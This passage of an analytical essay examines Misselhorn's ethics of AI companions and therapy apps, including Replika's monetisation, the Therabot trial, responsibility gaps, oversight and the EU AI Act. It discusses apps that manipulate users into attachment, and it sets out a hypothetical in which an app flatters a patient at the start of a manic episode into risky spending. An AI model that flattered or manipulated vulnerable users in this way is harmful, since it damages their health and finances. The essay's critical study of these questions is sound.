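Replika is her example of such a product. Its maker, Luka, offers it as a friend, and Misselhorn says it comes with the promise of treating loneliness and depression. She told Heinicke that it is a commercial system whose users must pay to unlock certain functions, including erotic ones. In her view, such apps are designed to force attachment through manipulation, not merely to encourage it. Free apps do not reassure her, because they usually make money from advertising or their users' data.

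According to the youth magazine fluter, Replika users can buy gems in the app and spend them on new clothes for their avatar, on making it a football expert, or on choosing its relationship to them, such as friend, business coach or lover. Luka says that sixty per cent of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, a figure fluter could not confirm. According to Doering's *Liebe zu KI* (2026), an AI companion with all its functions costs about ten to thirty euros a month.

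These sums are small, and Doering also notes that many people try out a companion out of curiosity and enjoy provoking it. Someone who does this for an evening is hardly a victim. The case against the business model is strongest when a user becomes attached to a chatbot that is free as a friend and then has to pay to have it as a lover, because the product has helped create the wish it charges for. Human therapists also charge for their attention, but they may not offer patients an erotic relationship for a higher fee.

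Misselhorn regrets that so many of the most striking uses of AI are in creative work, care, psychology and social life, where people do the work well and enjoy it. She gives Heinicke three reasons why AI is used there. Social applications are easy to program, because people's tendency to anthropomorphize produces much of the effect. They can draw on large amounts of data that seem free to use, although collecting the data often violates copyright or personal rights. And programmers are tempted by abilities that seem central to being human. She would prefer incentives to apply AI to problems for which people have no good solutions. Her complaint fits psychotherapy less well than art, because there may be too few therapists even if they do the work well.

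### Dulled responses and sex robots

Misselhorn also worries about how people treat machines that look or behave like living things. When ZKM's *Digital Salon* (2021) announced a public talk with her, it raised the question of whether people have moral obligations to robots that stir their compassion. She had told DWIH New York that people have no obligations to a machine without consciousness. But she considers it wrong to habitually abuse humanlike or animal-like robots that can arouse empathy, because this presumably harms people's moral judgment and motivation towards other people and animals.

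The word "presumably" matters because the whole objection depends on a causal claim. If kicking robot dogs doesn't make people treat real dogs worse, it does no morally relevant harm to the robot or anyone else. The mechanism she has in mind is plausible for someone who feels empathy for the robot and learns to suppress it, but less plausible for someone who never felt anything for it.

Sex robots are the hardest case. Misselhorn notes in her preface that their makers want them to serve even desires that are morally offensive or illegal in real life, and she asks whether the campaign to stop these robots is right. Her argument about abuse supports only part of such a ban. It counts against a robot that simulates refusal so that its owner can override it. Bendel and Kreis, who also discuss this case, say that one can condemn the owner's behaviour and fear that he will carry it over to people,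 even though the robot has no moral claims. Misselhorn's argument would not apply to a sex robot that nobody mistreats, so to oppose one she would have to rely on her objections to manipulation.

### A patient needs someone who perceives the suffering

Her objection to therapy apps goes beyond manipulation. She told Heinicke that even a classical psychoanalyst, who is very reserved, provides an underlying empathy that sustains the relationship. At the very least, she argues, someone must perceive the patient's suffering as suffering. Without this recognition by another subject, the patient becomes to some extent a mere object, because the treatment assumes that they have no real claim to be heard by someone who can understand them. She concludes that therapists should accompany the use of such apps, which should not be offered as a replacement for therapists.

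She also has a practical objection to using apps on their own for mild depression or phobias, as some people would allow. What looks like a phobia may be depression, and she doubts that AI understands the context well enough to notice.

She also suggests that expecting people to fit into tightly timed routines and perform as flawlessly as machines may contribute to mental illness. If so, treatment by a machine would repeat the problem and could make things worse. Apps might also distract from the social causes of illness. She presents these points as questions for practitioners, saying that as a philosopher she cannot put forward empirical hypotheses about whether therapies work. She often criticises scientists who consider themselves experts on ethics, and does not want to make the reverse mistake.

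### The Therabot trial

A year later, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) published *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* in *NEJM AI*. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot, a chatbot trained on expert-curated therapy dialogues, and the other 104 to a waiting list. The treatment lasted four weeks, and the researchers measured symptoms again after eight.

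Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in four weeks with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety scores fell by 2.3 points in four weeks with Therabot and by 0.1 on the waiting list, and participants at risk of an eating disorder also improved more with the chatbot. Participants used it for more than six hours on average and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with human therapists.

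These results count against the suspicion that treatment by a machine makes patients worse, at least over eight weeks. They do not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because the comparison group received no treatment. They also do not show how an app performs without supervision, because staff read the chatbot's messages after it had sent them, and stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply. This arrangement is closer to the human accompaniment Misselhorn demands than to an app on its own, although the staff were there to prevent harm, not to give patients the recognition she has in mind.

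Patients' ratings of the relationship do not refute her either, because she expects people to feel understood by a program, as ELIZA's users did. A questionnaire can measure whether patients feel that someone perceives their suffering, but not whether the machine actually perceives it. Better symptom scores cannot settle the moral question of whether patients have a claim to a person who does.

The scores do make her conclusion harder to accept. Without a supervised chatbot, someone on a waiting list may go months without any help, and it is hard to see how that shows more respect for their suffering. Misselhorn could accept the chatbot as a stopgap and direct her criticism at a health system that offers nothing else.

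Her condition about manipulation can also be tested. Researchers could give one group a chatbot that expresses sympathy and another the same advice in neutral language. If both groups recovered equally well, therapy apps would not need to simulate feeling, and her claim that they always manipulate would lose its basis. Heinz and colleagues compared Therabot with a waiting list, so their trial did not test this.

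### What a survey of companion users could test

Luka's figure for romantic relationships, even if correct, does not show whether those users are better or worse off. A survey could test part of what Misselhorn fears. If it found that young people who use a chatbot as a friend are lonelier than others their age, that would fit her worry about vulnerable users. But a single survey could not show whether lonely people seek out companion chatbots, the chatbots make people lonely, or both.

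The survey could also ask users whether they have close friends. If nearly all of them do, chatbots have probably not replaced friends for most users, though they could still have done so for a few heavy users.

To test for the dulling she fears, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and observe how they behave when a friend is upset or disagrees with them. Loneliness and number of friends don't measure it, because a young person can have several close friends and still treat them with less patience after a year with a companion chatbot that never objects.

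## Responsibility, legal status and the regulation of AI

Misselhorn doubts that there will always be someone responsible when a companion or therapy app harms a person. On her account, the machine itself cannot be responsible. Many people build, sell and use such a system, and the more independently it behaves, the less any of them can foresee what it will do. If a harmful decision cannot be traced to any of them, she speaks of a responsibility gap. Heinicke opened his interview with her by asking about this term, which he had found in her book on AI and empathy.

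In the Adenauer Foundation paper, Misselhorn traces the term "responsibility gap" to Robert Sparrow's 2007 article on killer robots. Andreas Matthias had already used it in the title of a 2004 article, which is listed in *Verantwortungsvoller Einsatz von KI*, a reading list from the German bioethics centre DRZE. Matthias wrote about learning machines in general, which is closer to the way Misselhorn now uses the term.

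### When nobody meets the conditions

Misselhorn names four conditions for holding someone responsible for an action: they acted of their own free will, the action would not have happened without them, they intended it or at least accepted its consequences, and they knew those consequences or could have found out about them with reasonable effort.

Sparrow describes a weapon that commits a crime nobody intended, could foresee or could control after its launch. No human meets all four conditions in this case. Misselhorn adds that nobody could have prevented the killing. That goes too far, because the commander could have left the robot in its hangar. However, the commander had no reason to do so, and the argument therefore depends mostly on foresight.

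Misselhorn thinks the argument also applies outside war, especially to self-driving cars. A hypothetical therapy app shows how it would apply. A doctor prescribes the app to a woman with depression. After three weeks she tells the app that she is sleeping four hours a night, has never felt better and wants to put her savings into a friend's café. The app has learned that she responds well to encouragement, so it congratulates her. But she is at the start of her first manic episode. A week later the money is gone and she is in hospital.

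On Misselhorn's conditions, nobody is responsible for this. The app contributed to it but has no free will. Its developer did not want it to happen and had tested the app on thousands of conversations, including some with manic patients, whom the app recognised as manic. It failed here only because of what it had learned from this user. The doctor had made a reasonable diagnosis and checked that the app was approved. The patient followed the advice of an app her doctor had prescribed, and was too ill to question it.

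With small changes to the story, someone would be responsible. If the developer's testers had seen two such replies and the company had released the app anyway, it would have accepted the consequences. If the patient's file mentioned an earlier manic episode, the doctor could have known about the danger. So the size of the responsibility gap depends on how much effort counts as reasonable, which Misselhorn does not specify.

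A sceptic could deny that there is a gap even in the original story. The developer did not foresee this reply to this patient, but it knew that an app with a hundred thousand users would eventually give someone bad advice. If that general knowledge is enough, the company accepted the harm when it released the app. But a doctor who regularly prescribes an approved drug also knows that it will seriously harm a few patients, and nobody blames her for each case.

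Unlike the drug, the app gives advice. A human therapist who did what the app did might well deserve blame, so people look for someone to blame and are troubled when they find nobody. Misselhorn's account of responsibility therefore depends on her account of agency. If the app decides nothing, the patient has suffered an accident with a faulty product, and the case doesn't need a special name.

### Does responsibility always lie with humans?

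On its web page for the paper, the Adenauer Foundation writes that responsibility always lies with humans, never with machines. Read as a statement of fact, this contradicts the idea of a responsibility gap, because no human is responsible in the therapy case. Yet the foundation then asks how responsibility gaps can be closed, which assumes that they exist.

The sentence from the web page does not appear in the paper. Misselhorn's guideline there is to ensure human control and responsibility, which implies that they are not automatic. Her position is consistent if it means that only humans can bear responsibility, and that designers, users and lawmakers have a duty to make sure somebody does.

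This duty is hard to fulfil. A parliament can decide who pays for the damage, but that does not mean anyone foresaw the damage. A clinic that simply appoints an employee to be responsible for whatever the app does is making that employee a scapegoat. To close the gap in Misselhorn's sense, people have to act before the harm occurs, by making the system more predictable, giving someone real control over it or not using it at all.

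### What counts as control

Misselhorn uses three terms from military planning to describe how much control people have over a system. With a human in the loop, a person makes every decision, if necessary by remote control. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in any more.

Misselhorn rejects the seemingly easy solution of keeping someone on the loop and perhaps having them accept responsibility at the press of a button. As with weapons, she argues that people's attention fails and that they often know only what the system reports. She adds that users have reason to trust a system over their own doubts, because it has to pass a series of quality checks during development. She also finds it unfair to hold users fully responsible when the programmers' algorithms were decisive and the users merely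 failed to stop the system. She concludes that there is a risk of a responsibility gap even with a human in the loop, and she sees this as support for human rights organisations that demand "meaningful control".

The therapy app shows how much this would require. Suppose one therapist supervises a hundred patients who each exchange sixty messages a week with the app. At ten seconds a message, she would spend almost seventeen hours a week reading. The app could save her time by showing her only the messages it rates as worrying, but she would then miss the reply about the café, which it rated as harmless. To have meaningful control, she would need fewer patients, a selection of messages that does not depend on the app's ratings, and regular conversations with the patients themselves. These changes would make the app more expensive and remove part of the reason for using it.

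The same difficulty affects Misselhorn's wider case for moral machines, which rests partly on the argument that people often cannot watch a machine constantly. If control means constant watching, her demand that people always keep control rules out moral machines in the places where she thinks they are needed. If it means choosing the system's values, reviewing its records and being able to switch it off, people can keep control, but in the therapy case they would probably have noticed the mistake too late.

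Her suggestion that programmers should bear much, perhaps most, of the responsibility also fits poorly with another part of the same paper, where she argues that programmers do not make a machine's decisions because they can foresee them less and less. But without foresight, they do not meet her own knowledge condition for responsibility. She could say that they are responsible for releasing something they cannot predict. That is reasonable, but the sceptic gives the same answer, and it would leave far fewer responsibility gaps than she assumes. The word "programmers" has also become less precise since 2019, because the company that sells a therapy app today has often built it on a language model that another company trained.

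### Should software have a legal status?

Lawyers face a more practical version of the problem. Under the basic rule of German liability law, an injured person must show that somebody acted intentionally or negligently. The woman in the therapy case could not show this, so under that rule alone she would receive no compensation.

Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte*, proposed resolving such cases by giving software agents a legal status of their own. He argued that people lose a great deal of control when software makes autonomous decisions, which makes serious responsibility gaps unavoidable. Most German civil law experts think the traditional rules are sufficient, but Teubner replied that those rules are designed only for human action and cannot fill the gaps.

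He does not want to give software the full rights of a person. In his model, a software agent could conclude contracts on someone's behalf, and whoever uses it would be liable for its mistakes as breaches of duty, much as a business is liable for its human assistants. In the therapy case, a court would ask whether the app's reply fell below the standard for such advice. If it did, the operator would have to pay, even though no human had been careless. Bora (2019), in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*, found this limited form of legal status plausible. His title describes legal subjects as addresses for communication, and a company can be such an address without being conscious.

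Misselhorn joined the debate on 2 October 2019 with *Digitale Rechtssubjekte, Handlungsfähigkeit und Verantwortung aus philosophischer Sicht*, an article on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog. She calls Teubner's longer journal article, which set out his theory, pathbreaking. She stresses that she writes as a philosopher and not as a lawyer, and discusses what the theory assumes about agency and responsibility and how these assumptions affect his legal proposals. *Rechtstheoretische Konzeptionen von Rechtssubjektivität*, a study of who or what can be a legal subject, refers readers to both her contribution and Teubner's.

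Her general position leaves room for Teubner's proposal. Making the operator liable requires only her claim that machines can act, since a human or a company still pays. But her position counts against making the software alone liable. A company could then set up a small fund for each app and disclaim any further involvement, so that the patient might get some money without any human having taken responsibility.

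Misselhorn and Teubner differ more over who should pay. Teubner would hold the user of the software liable, and in the therapy case that might be a clinic. Misselhorn finds it unfair to put the whole burden on users. Their positions are closer if the clinic can recover the money from the developer.

Lawmakers have also reduced the problem without creating digital legal subjects. In Germany, the registered keeper of a car, including a self-driving one, is generally liable for injuries it causes, even if nobody was at fault. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, including medically recognised psychological harm, even if they were not negligent. But a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have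 discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, so some victims of unforeseeable failures may still receive nothing.

### Her demands and the AI Act

Misselhorn's public demands on regulation are mostly general principles. A search turned up no public statement by her on the European Union's AI Act or on the market power of large technology companies. In the interview with Heinicke, she criticizes companies for how they design their products and obtain their data. Still, several rules in the AI Act address problems she raises.

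Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers cited the weak scientific basis of such systems and the power that employers and schools have over the people concerned. Both reasons fit Misselhorn's criticism, but she also objects to software that analyses a patient's face and voice in therapy, which the ban does not cover. The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as facial expressions or tone of voice. The Act therefore does not stop an employer from using software to look for signs of frustration in the wording of staff emails, though data protection and labour law may prevent it.

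The Act also bans manipulative techniques, but only if they seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A therapy app that feigns sympathy but helps its users would be legal, though Misselhorn would still object to it as manipulative. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, but her comparison with optical illusions suggests that telling them will have little effect.

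The rules on human oversight come closest to her idea of meaningful control. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override them and stop them. The design must also enable these people to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Misselhorn sees this danger in users who trust a machine because it has passed its quality checks. But an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 in sensitive areas such as employment and migration, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already require safety approval. A prescribed therapy app would probably belong to the second group.

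The Act gives little support to her demand that machines should not decide whether people live or die. It exempts systems built exclusively for military purposes, and cars come mainly under separate vehicle rules. A 2021 German law requires self-driving cars to give human life the highest priority and forbids them to choose between people based on personal characteristics. It also requires a human supervisor who can switch the car off remotely. Misselhorn considers this kind of supervision, known as "on the loop", insufficient to prevent a responsibility gap.

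### The call for a pause

In the Adenauer Foundation paper, Misselhorn cites an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. She notes that an impressive number of AI researchers signed it, and uses it to show how urgent machine ethics is. In March 2023 the institute published a much more drastic letter, which called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and warned that humanity might lose control of its civilisation.

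The search found no public statement by Misselhorn for or against this pause, or on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Her support for the earlier letter does not imply that she supports the later one, since a person can want more research on moral machines without wanting people to stop building them.

Under her conditions for responsibility, a laboratory that carried on despite such warnings could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody had foreseen a disaster of the kind described in the letter, if one of its systems caused one. Like the developer of the therapy app, it could still say that it had not foreseen the particular way the disaster happened. That defence is weaker for a laboratory, because the greater the possible harm, the more effort people can reasonably be expected to make before taking the risk.
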